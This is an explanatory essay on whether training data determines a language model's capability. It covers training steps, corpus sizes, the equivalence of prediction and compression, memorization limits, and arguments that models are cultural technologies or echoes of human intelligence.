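# Whether Training Data Determines a Language Model's Capability, and How a Model Reflects Collective Human Intelligence

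## How a language model gets its abilities, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a computer program that estimates what comes next in a text. Chatbots run on such models, as do programs that write software or search the web for people. Developers start with a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and give them random values. An automatic procedure then changes the parameters a little at a time until the network is good at predicting a very large body of text, called the training corpus. The model picks up the grammar and chemistry it uses this way, without programmers writing them down. People wrote much of the corpus, directly or indirectly, which is why there is an argument about whose competence the finished model has.

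Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) implements a complete small language model and its training in 200 lines of Python. Karpathy regards everything else in a large system as a matter of efficiency. Following one sentence through one training step shows the core of the method.

### One sentence, one training step

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens, the units that a model reads and predicts. A token averages roughly three quarters of an English word, because long or rare words split into pieces. The words in "Salt melts ice on the road." are short and common, so a typical tokenizer would produce seven tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. It then replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models, most of which have a vocabulary of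 250,624 entries. The team published its corpus, its code and many intermediate versions of the models, including much that companies usually keep private.

The model turns each token number into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The K2-Horizon model with about 7 billion parameters uses 4,096 numbers per token and 36 layers. Inside each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier positions into later ones, so the list at "ice" also depends on "salt" and "melts". Information doesn't move from later positions to earlier ones, because that would give the model access to the next word, which it is supposed to predict.

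At every position, the model then scores each token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose a half-trained model gives the true next tokens the following probabilities (the figures are illustrative).

| Text so far | True next token | Probability p | Surprise, −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | melts | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Salt melts | ice | 0.20 | 1.61 |
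| Salt melts ice | on | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| Salt melts ice on | the | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Salt melts ice on the | road | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Salt melts ice on the road | . | 0.30 | 1.20 |

The loss on this sentence is 2.09, the average of the last column. Loss is a model's average surprise at the true next token, and lower is better. A model that gave every true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

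The procedure next calculates how to change the parameters, starting from how the scores should change. After "Salt melts", the model gave "ice" a probability of 0.20, which is 0.80 short of certainty, so the procedure pushes the score of "ice" up by an amount proportional to 0.80. It pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's probability, so if "snow" had a probability of 0.15, its score goes down by an amount proportional to 0.15. Backpropagation then uses the chain rule of calculus to carry these pushes back through the layers and find how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. Every parameter moves a very small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. If the model were given the same sentence again immediately, it might give "ice" a probability of 0.21.

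In practice, each training step combines the pushes from many sentences. In four of the K2-Horizon models, each step used about 20 million tokens, and training ran for 1.1 million steps. Sentences about salted butter and melting snow push on the same parameters as the sentence about the road, and the changes that last are mostly those that lower the loss across many texts.

A model that assigned equal probability to each of 250,624 tokens would have a loss of about 12.4. The largest K2-Horizon model finished this kind of training at about 0.98, which corresponds to a geometric average probability of roughly 38% for the true next token. But a loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing the text it was measured on. The same model's loss was 0.88 halfway through training, 8 trillion tokens earlier. The K2 Team then changed the mixture to include more web pages and less source code, and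 the loss probably rose because the new text was harder to predict. Loss is therefore distinct from capability, which is what a model can do on tasks.

### How much text

Pretraining is training on next-token prediction over the whole corpus. It is the first and broadest stage and uses most of the computation. Published corpus sizes have grown quickly. The Kimi Team reported 15.5 trillion tokens in *Kimi K2* (2025). The Chinese company Z.ai went from 23 trillion tokens for GLM-4.5 to 28.5 trillion for GLM-5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5 Scales Up* (2026). DeepSeek used 32 and 33 trillion for the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Only rough estimates exist for frontier models as a whole. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts the figure somewhere between tens and hundreds of trillions in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026).

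The K2-Horizon corpus has 22 trillion tokens, which is in the middle of the published range. If all of it were English prose, it would be about 16 trillion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need more than 120,000 years to read it.

These counts are only a rough measure of how much text a corpus contains, because a tokenizer that packs more text into each token yields a smaller total for the same text. *Motif 3* (2026) uses a custom tokenizer whose tokens can span several words, and its 12.5 trillion tokens correspond to more than 15 trillion in any of the tokenizers it was compared with. Corpora also differ in content. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that automated pipelines produced them, for example by rewriting passages or working out solutions to mathematics problems. Describing a recent corpus as "what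 people have written" is therefore a simplification, since machines generated some of the text from human writing.

### Tuning after pretraining

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet tuned. It continues text, whether or not the continuation helps the user. Given a question about removing candle wax from a tablecloth, it may add a second question, because web pages often list questions together. Developers have several methods for making a base model more helpful, and most current models go through more than one.

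Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but on a much smaller set of demonstrations that each pair a request with a good response. This stage still used 330 billion tokens for the largest K2-Horizon model, about 2% of the pretraining total. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, developers often add mid-training, in which the model continues to predict the next token but on longer, more carefully chosen documents.

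Demonstrations are hard to use when quality is a matter of taste. For those cases, *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method of learning from human ratings. People rank several of the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and its predictions are used as scores to train the first model further.

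That further training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, something scores them, and the better-scored ones become more likely. The score can reflect a person's taste, or it can come from a program that checks whether the answer to an equation is right or whether software passes its tests. The company Arcee prefers such checks wherever a task allows them and uses a learned scoring model elsewhere, according to its *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

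In a simplified example of group-based reinforcement learning, a model attempts one mathematics problem eight times and gets the right answer twice. Right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.25. Training makes the tokens in the two successful attempts more likely, because they scored 0.75 above the average, and the tokens in the six failed attempts less likely, because they scored 0.25 below it. This requires a way to recognize a right answer, but not a written solution. DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, first on demonstrations and then with this kind of reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate all the experts.

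How much each stage contributes is disputed. The K2 Team credits pretraining with most of a model's knowledge and general language ability, and sees the later stages as sharpening these in selected domains. This view is common among engineers, but the team is judging its own training recipe, and its view doesn't rule out skills that appear only in the later stages.

### Does the amount of data fix capability?

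The disagreement over training data involves two questions that people often confuse. One is what caused capability to rise. Corpora grew as capability rose, but so did model size and computation. These almost inevitably grow together, because training on each extra token takes computation, and a bigger model takes more per token. A chart of capability against corpus size therefore cannot separate their effects. Cases in which developers changed one factor and held another nearly constant are more useful.

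DeepSeek's two models are such a case, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters but almost the same amount of training text. The smaller one does worse on tests of knowledge, which the DeepSeek team attributes to its size. On reasoning tests it performs comparably when allowed to write out more intermediate steps before answering, though it still trails on the hardest multi-step tasks. *K2-Horizon* reports a tighter comparison, with four models trained on one corpus. Two of them are close in total size, but one uses all of its roughly 32 billion parameters for every token, while the other uses fewer than 5 billion of its 36 billion. After all the stages of training, the second matches the first or comes within a few points of it on every benchmark. Weighing model size against data therefore requires specifying whether size means total parameters or parameters used per token.

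Both comparisons vary the model and keep the training text the same. They rule out the simplest claim, that the number of tokens alone determines capability, but they don't show how much capability would fall with less text. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict loss from model size, amount of data and computation, can be used to estimate the effect of less text on loss, but not on task performance.

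Schmidt and colleagues survey evidence that training corpora are highly redundant and that the most useful subset of examples depends on the task and the budget. If so, a token count is a crude measure of how much a model can learn from a corpus. Patel calls data ["the real driver of progress"](#), meaning wider and better data at least as much as more of it. Learners also differ in sample efficiency, or how little data they need to reach a given level of skill; a child, for example, learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the data a model receives.

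### Is the competence the model's own?

Even if training text turned out to explain nearly everything a model can do, it would still be unclear what the model had acquired. One student might learn long division from a textbook and then divide numbers that appear nowhere in it, while another memorizes the answers at the back. Both got everything from the book, but most people would say that only the first has an ability of their own. Where an ability came from and what it consists of are separate questions, and evidence about one may not answer the other.

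The natural test is generalization, which means success on cases that differ from those in the training data. This is hard to test because a corpus of trillions of tokens may contain a near copy of a problem that looks new, and because people disagree about how different a case must be for success on it to count as generalization.

The dispute involves four views, which do not all answer the same question, and a person can consistently hold more than one. The first is that a model's competence is the compressed record of what people have written, adjusted by later tuning. The second is that a model is a cultural technology, which passes on and reorganizes what people have learned, as writing, print and library catalogues do. The third is that prediction at this scale forces a model to acquire general procedures, which are then its own whatever their source. The fourth is that people owe much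 of their own competence to evolved capacities. These act as a prior, meaning what a learner assumes or is built to favour before it sees any data, and no amount of text supplies them.

### Four senses of "reflects collective human intelligence"

Collective human intelligence is problem-solving ability spread across many people and their shared records. No single engineer could design and build an airliner, but an industry with its drawings and manuals can. The claim that a language model reflects this kind of intelligence has at least four meanings, and it can be true in one sense and false in another. For example, a system can store what people wrote without pooling their opinions, as an archive does, or pool opinions while keeping almost nothing of what anyone said, as an opinion poll does.

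A language model stores some of the text it was trained on. It can, for example, reproduce the opening of a famous speech when asked. But it cannot store all of that text. The published K2-Horizon pretraining data take up 21.6 terabytes, while the finished 7-billion-parameter model takes up 18 gigabytes, less than a thousandth as much.

A language model might be a summary of the regularities in what people wrote, rather than a store of the texts themselves. It would capture patterns such as how English plurals work, how a lease is laid out, and what usually follows when a character in a story hears a noise downstairs. Many such regularities appear in no single document, and possibly no author noticed them. A model could capture them very well while retaining little of the original text.

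The third meaning is an aggregate of many judgements. If 60 of every 100 writers who begin a sentence in a certain way finish it with the same word, the training loss is lowest when the model gives that word a probability of 0.60. In this respect, a base model's probabilities resemble a poll of its corpus, weighted by how much each person wrote. Pooling can cancel individual errors if people err in different directions, but it doesn't remove mistakes that most writers share. Tuning moves the probabilities toward whatever raters or automatic checks reward, so the comparison with a poll fits a base model better than a finished chatbot.

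Last, a model might be a participant that adds to shared knowledge, as a person does by contributing a proof or a working program that others use. Developers already train later models on large amounts of machine-generated text, but the amount of text is a poor measure of how much knowledge it adds. A short proof of an open problem adds more knowledge than a much longer rewritten encyclopedia page, which may add none.

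## The case that a model's competence is its training data, compressed

An untrained network produces gibberish. After pretraining, the same network can explain photosynthesis or translate from Portuguese, and almost all the information it took in came from the corpus. Some therefore view a model's competence as a compressed record of what people have written. They can add that learning to predict text and learning to compress it are mathematically the same task. On this view, a base model's abilities were already present in human writing as patterns, which training finds and stores compactly.

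### Why prediction and compression are the same task

Compressing a file means writing it in fewer bits, each a 0 or 1. Zip files use lossless compression, which lets the receiver rebuild the original exactly. Compression saves space by giving short codes to likely content and long codes to unlikely content, as Morse code gives the letter E a single dot. In 1948, Claude Shannon showed that the ideal code length for an item with probability p is −log2 p bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10.

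A method called arithmetic coding comes very close to these lengths. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same language model, and the sender wants to transmit "The kettle is hot", which is four tokens. The sender divides the range of numbers from 0 to 1 among the tokens in the vocabulary, giving each a share equal to its probability. The sender keeps only the share of the true first token, divides that share among the possible second tokens in the same way, and repeats this for the remaining tokens.

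| True next token | Probability p | Cost in bits, −log2 p | Range that remains | Code so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 10 |
| kettle | 1/8 | 3 | 0.59375 to 0.625 | 10011 |
| is | 1/2 | 1 | 0.59375 to 0.609375 | 100110 |
| hot | 1/4 | 2 | 0.6015625 to 0.60546875 | 10011010 |

The last range has a width of 1/256, the product of the four probabilities, and 8 bits are enough to identify it. The receiver runs the same model, finds that the number falls in the share of "The", and recovers the first token. It then divides that share using the model's predictions for what follows "The", recovers "kettle", and continues in the same way. Ordinary storage at 8 bits per character would take 136 bits for this phrase. With a better model that gave the four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2, 5 bits would be enough.

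Real probabilities are rarely so tidy, but the rounding adds at most 2 bits to the whole text, however long it is. Apart from that rounding, the compressed length is the model's total loss on the text, converted to bits. Loss uses natural logarithms, so the conversion multiplies it by 1.44. The sentence about salt and ice, with its average loss of 2.09, would take about 3 bits for each predicted token. Every training step that lowers the loss on a text also shortens the compressed file the model would produce.

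Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder than the reverse. One can count the bits the compressor adds for each possible next token and treat the token that adds the fewest as the most likely, but predictors built this way work poorly. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) explains why. It proves that next-token predictors are equivalent, to within 2 bits, to compressors that preserve order, meaning that texts in dictionary order get codes in the same order. For other compressors, the conversion can fail badly if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they exist. For example, suppose a file contains a million random-looking digits followed by the short key that generated them. A compressor that reads the whole file can store just the key, but a predictor working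 from left to right can't use the key until it has passed the digits. This result is compatible with the compression view, which only requires that a good predictor can be turned into a good compressor, and that is always possible.

### A text model that compressed pictures and sound

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, gave the idea its best-known demonstration. They combined arithmetic coding with Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters whose training data consisted mainly of web text, books and code. They then compressed three one-gigabyte datasets in pieces of 2,048 bytes. Chinchilla reduced Wikipedia text to 8.3% of its original size, against 32.3% for the common program gzip. It also reduced small greyscale patches of photographs to 48.0%, against 58.5% for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 21.0%, against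 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. (The paper's abstract has lower figures for Chinchilla on images and speech, 43.4% and 16.4%, but the ranking is the same.)

Chinchilla had seen few if any pictures or recordings in training. It compressed them well because a large language model adapts to a sequence as it processes it. Partway through a photograph, its predictions can already reflect that neighbouring points have similar brightness. Much smaller models trained only on Wikipedia did not adapt in this way. One with 3.2 million parameters compressed Wikipedia to 17% of its original size but more than doubled the size of the image data. Training on a large and varied corpus therefore gave Chinchilla general ways of finding patterns that work well outside the corpus. If its competence is a record of human writing, that record has to include them.

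However, the receiver also needs a copy of the model, and Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes. When Delétang and colleagues included them, a compressed gigabyte of data came to about 14,000% of its original size, so the model would save space only on datasets of roughly a terabyte or more.

However, the receiver doesn't need the finished model if both sides start with the same untrained network. The receiver decodes a little of the text, trains the network on it, and uses the updated network to decode the next part, while the sender trains its own copy in exactly the same way. The sender transmits only the code and a short training program. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) lists the leaders of a long-running contest, the Large Text Compression Benchmark, and one of the top two methods is a neural network that trains as it compresses. The length of such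 a file is the sum of the losses over one pass through the text. Pretraining that goes through its corpus once is therefore literally compression, and the size of the parameters doesn't add to the compressed size.

### Whether better compressors are more capable

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks. They used 31 public models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. To measure compression, they collected web pages, computer code and mathematics papers from 2023, recent enough that the models had probably not trained on them, and calculated how many bits per character each model needed to encode them. Models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher. The correlation between average bits per character and average benchmark score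 was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. The models came from many organizations and differed in design, tokenizer and training data.

The relation was much weaker when the text didn't match the task, such as when the researchers compared mathematics scores with compression of general web pages. They also left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit, because those models had apparently seen some of the test questions and scored higher than their compression predicted. They tested only base models, since tuning changes the probabilities a model assigns to text.

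Later tests have confirmed that compression and benchmark scores are linked, but not that the relationship is linear. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, examined coding models on a wider set of tasks and programming languages. They found that bits per character correlated at −0.956 with the logarithm of the score, so each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by roughly the same factor. They suspect the earlier straight line was a short stretch of this curve. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, tested 80 base models on 7,000 documents published around July 2026. They compared compression of technical text with accuracy on MMLU, an exam of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.884.

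Model size could explain much of these figures. In the test by Tan and colleagues, the number of parameters alone accounted for about 92% of the variation in compression. Larger models compress better and also score better, which would happen whether compression produced skill or size produced both.

Differences between models on particular kinds of text are better evidence for the compression view than the headline correlations. OLMo-3-32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's Gemma-4-31B are similar in size and fairly close on English news, which they compress to 8.05% and 7.46%. On encyclopedia articles in other languages the figures are 9.24% and 6.09%, probably because Gemma's corpus had far more text in those languages. After allowing for each model's overall compression, Tan and colleagues found that models unusually good at compressing code were also unusually good with scientific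 papers (a correlation of 0.838), but about as good as expected with news (−0.015). Differences between training corpora would produce this pattern and a general benefit of size wouldn't, although differences in design may contribute.

None of these tests shows that skill at compression has to come from a corpus. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) uses a neural network to approximate an ideal compressor for visual puzzles. In each puzzle, a few coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. The network has no pretraining, so it has to find the rule by compressing the puzzle. Compression can therefore produce some competence without a large record of human writing. Showing that a language model's competence is a compressed form of such a record also requires examining what its parameters can hold.

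### How much of the corpus fits in the model

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured storage by training small models on random strings, which have no patterns, so a model can lower its loss on them only by memorizing them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. After training, the researchers calculated how many fewer bits each string would take to encode with the model's help, and counted that saving as memorized. As they added strings, the total saving rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Across models of many sizes, it was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

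At that rate, 70 billion parameters hold 252 billion bits. Meta trained its Llama 3 model of this size on about 15 trillion tokens, so the model has about 0.017 bits of storage per training token.

The content of a token is far larger. We can estimate it from the number of bits a strong compressor needs. *Know Your Limits* (2025) gives 0.85 bits per byte of Wikipedia for compressors based on language models. An English token has about four and a half characters, at a byte each, so this comes to nearly 4 bits per token. The best model Tan and colleagues tested needed only about 0.6 bits per byte of news, or 2.7 bits per token. The storage is therefore roughly 160 to 230 times too small.

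The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is uncertain. It comes from random strings and models with at most 20 million parameters, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 from the same kind of experiment on a different family of models. But no plausible figure would close the gap. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel makes the most generous assumption possible by counting every bit of the Llama 3 file, or 16 bits per parameter, and still gets only about 0.07 bits per training token.

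A model doesn't have to spread its storage evenly across its corpus, so averages can mislead. A model with 252 billion bits of storage could hold about 65 billion tokens word for word, or nearly half a million books, if it stored nothing else. It can therefore memorize many passages, especially ones that appear on many websites, and still have memorized less than half of 1% of its corpus. From the rest, it can retain only patterns that many passages share.

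Morris and colleagues saw models shift from memorizing to generalizing when they replaced the random strings with web text. The models memorized individual passages until their storage was full. With still more text, they memorized less of each passage and began to predict unseen passages better. The researchers suggest that a full model can lower its loss further only by sharing information between passages. In the largest experiments, the models could complete some training passages exactly when given the first half, but they did this about equally often with passages outside the training set, which suggests that the completed text was predictable rather than memorized.

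Some of the shared patterns are facts and some are procedures. In the conversation with Patel, Karpathy calls what a model knows from its corpus a "hazy recollection". He distinguishes it from a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods, which the network also learns in pretraining. Karpathy would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the core. If that works, a model could lose most of its record of human writing and remain competent. Calling its competence a "compressed record" would then explain where the competence came from but poorly describe what it consists of.

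### The blurry JPEG

In a well-known essay, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang compares the chatbot to a JPEG, an image format that saves space by permanently discarding detail. Chiang imagines someone who is about to lose access to the internet and wants to keep the web on a server with 1% of the necessary space. They write a program that stores statistical regularities in the text and answers questions with the gist of what people wrote. On this account, a chatbot's fluent but false statements are compression artifacts. Chiang compares them to a 2013 error by a Xerox photocopier, which labelled three rooms of different sizes on a floor plan as 14.13 square metres each. Because the labels looked similar, the copier's software had stored only one and reused it for all three rooms.

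The storage arithmetic supports Chiang's main point, that the text itself is mostly gone. The imagined ratio of 100 to 1 is too low, since 15 trillion tokens of English would take up about 67 terabytes, nearly 500 times the size of a 140-gigabyte model. But the comparison with a picture is less accurate at this ratio. Even a very blurry JPEG keeps a rough version of every part of the image, whereas 0.017 bits per character is too little to keep a rough version of every passage. A model keeps what many passages have in common and loses most of what is peculiar to one. This strengthens Chiang's explanation of false statements. When a user asks where an obscure poet was born, the model may have nothing stored about that poet but can still name a town where such a poet might have been born.

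Chinchilla helped store photographs and speech that weren't in its corpus, whereas a JPEG of a cat doesn't help store a photograph of a bridge. In this respect, a trained model is more like the JPEG format than a JPEG file. The format builds in general facts about photographs, such as that brightness usually changes gradually.

Losing the right information seems to be part of how a model becomes capable, though the word "blurry" suggests that any loss is damage. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) also treats training as lossy compression, but defines good compression as keeping the information relevant to a goal. In its measurements, models first gain information that helps with prediction and then slowly lose detail about their input. The information they keep differs between models and predicts their benchmark results. Across 47 models, for instance, performance correlated at 0.76 with how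 much information a model held about which responses people prefer.

Chiang anticipated some of this. He pointed out that the best way to compress a file with a million sums is probably to write a calculator program, which could also do sums that aren't in the file. He doubted that language models had learned the rules of arithmetic, because GPT-3, on which ChatGPT was built, got only about 10% of five-digit additions and subtractions right. Later models do such sums reliably, so this example no longer counts against them, though correct answers alone don't show how a model produced them.

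Chiang also said the comparison would become obsolete if models' output were as good as their input, so that developers could train new models on it. Developers now do this on a large scale, as the K2-Horizon corpus shows. This is not quite a clean test, because Chiang was thinking of a copy of a copy, while much synthetic text reworks human writing. Still, he predicted that developers would make every effort to keep machine-written text out of their corpora, and many now deliberately generate it for training.

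### Does fast catch-up show that data drives progress?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel applies a similar idea to the whole industry. Patel starts from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. A company that has fallen behind can send a leading model many questions through its public interface and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. It can't obtain the leader's training settings or design improvements this way. Patel reasons that if those were responsible for most progress, catching up would take longer, so data must matter more.

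The weak point in this argument is that distillation can pass on an advantage whatever its source. Suppose a company builds the best model solely through a better network design. The model's answers will be better as a result, and a competitor that trains on them will gain some of the benefit without learning about the design. Fast catch-up through distillation would therefore show that developers can transfer competence as data, but not that better data created it.

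Training tricks can also spread in other ways. Developers such as DeepSeek and the K2 Team describe their methods in long technical reports, and engineers change employers. A laggard may also succeed simply because it gets enough computing power a few months later. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that most of the innovations it tested gave small savings in computation, and that these savings together made up less than 10% of the estimated total improvement at the 2025 frontier. This is consistent with Patel's view that small tricks matter little. But the paper attributes much of the remaining improvement to changes that help more as computation grows, which makes computing power a serious alternative to data as an explanation.

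More direct evidence favours data, at least for pretraining. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues from experience that better datasets have improved models far more than most recent changes in design. Millidge makes exceptions for mid-training and reinforcement learning with automatic checks, but notes that both depend heavily on the right data. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* likewise calls "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer, since the term usually covers any reduction in the computation needed for a given capability, including those from better data.

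*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on Patel's site, tried to measure separately how much model design and data contributed to progress. It compared the design of GPT-2, from 2019, with that of the much more recent OLMo-2. It also compared OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, with UltraFineWeb, a far larger and more carefully filtered corpus. The newer data made more difference than the newer design. The write-up warns against concluding that work on models was unimportant. That caution is justified because design changes that help mainly at large scale would look minor in a smaller experiment. Better data is also partly a product of machine learning research, since some developers filter web text with a classifier trained to predict which pages will improve a model's performance.

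## The case that a model is a cultural technology, and whether borrowed competence is the model's own

If a model keeps mostly what many passages have in common, it resembles writing, print and library catalogues, which are older inventions that let people use what others have worked out. The psychologist Alison Gopnik proposed this comparison, and Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They argue that the usual debate over whether models are or will soon become intelligent agents rests on a mistake about what models are.

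Their co-author Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, gives the clearest definition of "cultural technology". All technologies are cultural in a loose sense, because people pass them on. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025) reserves the term for technologies that change how people pass things on, such as printing but not the steam engine. Farrell and colleagues add that models are also social technologies, like markets, bureaucracies and elections, which turn scattered knowledge into a form that many people can act on. A model can restate a book's argument in plainer language or combine it with another argument, whereas a catalogue only points to the book.

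### Prices as lossy summaries

Farrell and colleagues call a model a lossy representation of its corpus, meaning it is incomplete and selective, and nobody can reconstruct the corpus from it. They mainly compare a model to the market price, which the economist Friedrich Hayek described as a summary of economic facts too numerous for anyone to know.

Suppose, for example, that at a price of P dollars per kilogram, buyers want 100 − P tonnes of vanilla a week and growers offer P − 20 tonnes. The price settles at $60, where the two amounts are equal. Then either a cyclone reduces what growers offer by 10 tonnes at every price, or a popular new ice cream adds 10 tonnes to what buyers want.

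| Situation | Buyers want | Growers offer | Price | Tonnes sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 100 − P | P − 20 | $60 | 40 |
| Cyclone | 100 − P | P − 30 | $65 | 35 |
| New ice cream | 110 − P | P − 20 | $65 | 45 |

A baker who sees the price of vanilla rise to $65 has a reason to use less of it, and doesn't need to know why the price rose. But the price leaves out almost all other information, including the cause of the rise, since different events can lead to the same price.

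A model's probabilities similarly combine the choices of many writers, which nobody can then separate. Farrell and colleagues argue, for example, that a person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's outputs during tuning.

A summary can leave out details that matter a great deal to some people. Grain traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners bought from farmers by grade, then mixed poorer grain with just enough good grain to qualify for the higher grade. They profited, at the farmers' expense, from differences that the grades ignored. In language models, Farrell and colleagues expect the losses to fall on whatever is rare in the training data or entirely new, because training rewards accuracy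 on average.

The comparison between a model and a price has limits. A price moves whenever people trade, while a model's parameters normally stay fixed between updates. Traders also risk their own money on what they believe, whereas a sentence in a model's corpus counts whether or not the writer had checked it. But a model has the advantage that it can take the next step itself, for instance by writing a letter, while a price does nothing until somebody reads it and acts.

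Farrell and colleagues nevertheless sharply distinguish models from agents. People and other animals perceive a changing world and act on it. They build models of that world, revise them as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Large models only sample and generate text and images, according to the paper, and scaling (adding data and computing power to current designs) won't turn them into agents. The authors concede that an artificial system could in principle have these capacities, since human brains do. Farrell's later essay, *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (2025), traces the limitation to a lack of contact with the world. People experiment and write down what they find, and models learn from the writing.

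### Retrieval, synthesis and formula

Shalizi (2026) broke the thesis into steps in a March talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*. The first step is to describe generative AI as information retrieval. The evidence comes from influence functions, which estimate how a model's response would change if a particular training document had counted for more or less. Roger Grosse and colleagues made this technique practical for large language models in 2023. In one case that Shalizi shows, it traced a model's response to a passage from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*.

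Retrieval can't fully explain what models do, because they also produce text they could never have memorized. Shalizi calls this synthesis and explains it by formula, a broad term for genres, templates, stock phrases and other recurring patterns. A model that has learned the form of a cover letter can write one for a job that didn't exist when its training ended. Formula also explains a familiar kind of error. Shalizi says one output was all wrong about him but entirely right about many similar people.

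Shalizi uses "formulaic" as a neutral description, since much of human culture is formulaic too. Scientific papers follow a fixed order so that readers can quickly find which chemicals or algorithms the researchers used. Singers of oral epics compose as they perform, using ready-made phrases and scenes that fit the metre. In *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung*, Farrell compares a model to the tradition these singers draw on, rather than to a singer. This comparison is only partly convincing, because a singer has to choose the phrases and fit them together for each audience, and a model does some of that work when it writes a story on request.

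Shalizi's conclusion relies on a distinction from *The House of Intellect* (1959) by the historian Jacques Barzun. For Barzun, intelligence belongs to an individual and dies with its owner, while intellect is intelligence that people have stored in a form they can share, such as the alphabet, which millions have learned but could never have invented. On this view, models are mechanized intellect. They give access to the outward forms of a great many traditions, but not to those of small or unwritten languages, or to anything secret, offline or really new. The economist Brad DeLong accepts this analysis and goes further. In a repost of *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, DeLong (2026) calls five thousand years of accumulated writing the real superintelligence and treats models as a fast way to access it.

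A formula can be a stock phrase, but it can also be a method that works on new cases, like long division. So even if models have learned humanity's formulas, we can't infer from that how much they can do with them. Shalizi suspects that models often learn shortcuts that approximate a method and fail badly on unfamiliar cases. That is a claim about how models work internally, and it needs separate evidence.

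### Block's table machine

The inference from "the model learned this from people" to "the intelligence is theirs and not the model's" needs a further premise, that competence acquired from others is not one's own. The best-known example that seems to support this premise comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who argued in 1981 that behaviour alone can't show whether something is intelligent.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a machine built to hold a typed conversation for an hour. A large team first writes out every possible conversation of that length in which one party's replies are sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine searches for the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types that conversation's second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The machine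 would converse as well as a person. Yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it shows is that of its programmers, who thought of any clever pun it makes.

Block gives a human parallel in which Jones plays two chess grandmasters at the same time by copying each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant, but they are not evidence that Jones is good at chess.

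Block does not extend this reasoning to all machines, though many people would say something similar about a chatbot. He considers the objection that, by the same reasoning, any machine would have only its designers' intelligence. He answers that a machine with mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, just as a person's intelligence belongs to that person even if the parents did a great deal to produce it. The table machine's fault is that it only echoes others, which is different from having learned from them.

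A language model also can't work the way the table machine does. Block cites an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block notes that a branching version, with one prepared reply to each thing the judge might say, would need less storage, but it would still have about 10^750 branches if the judge makes 50 remarks. A model with 70 billion parameters can store something like 10^11 bits, so it can hold some prepared answers but has to work out nearly all its replies when the question comes.

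Block answers the storage problem by saying that the machine only has to be logically possible. That is enough to refute a definition of intelligence, which was his purpose, but it doesn't make the machine a good description of any system that exists.

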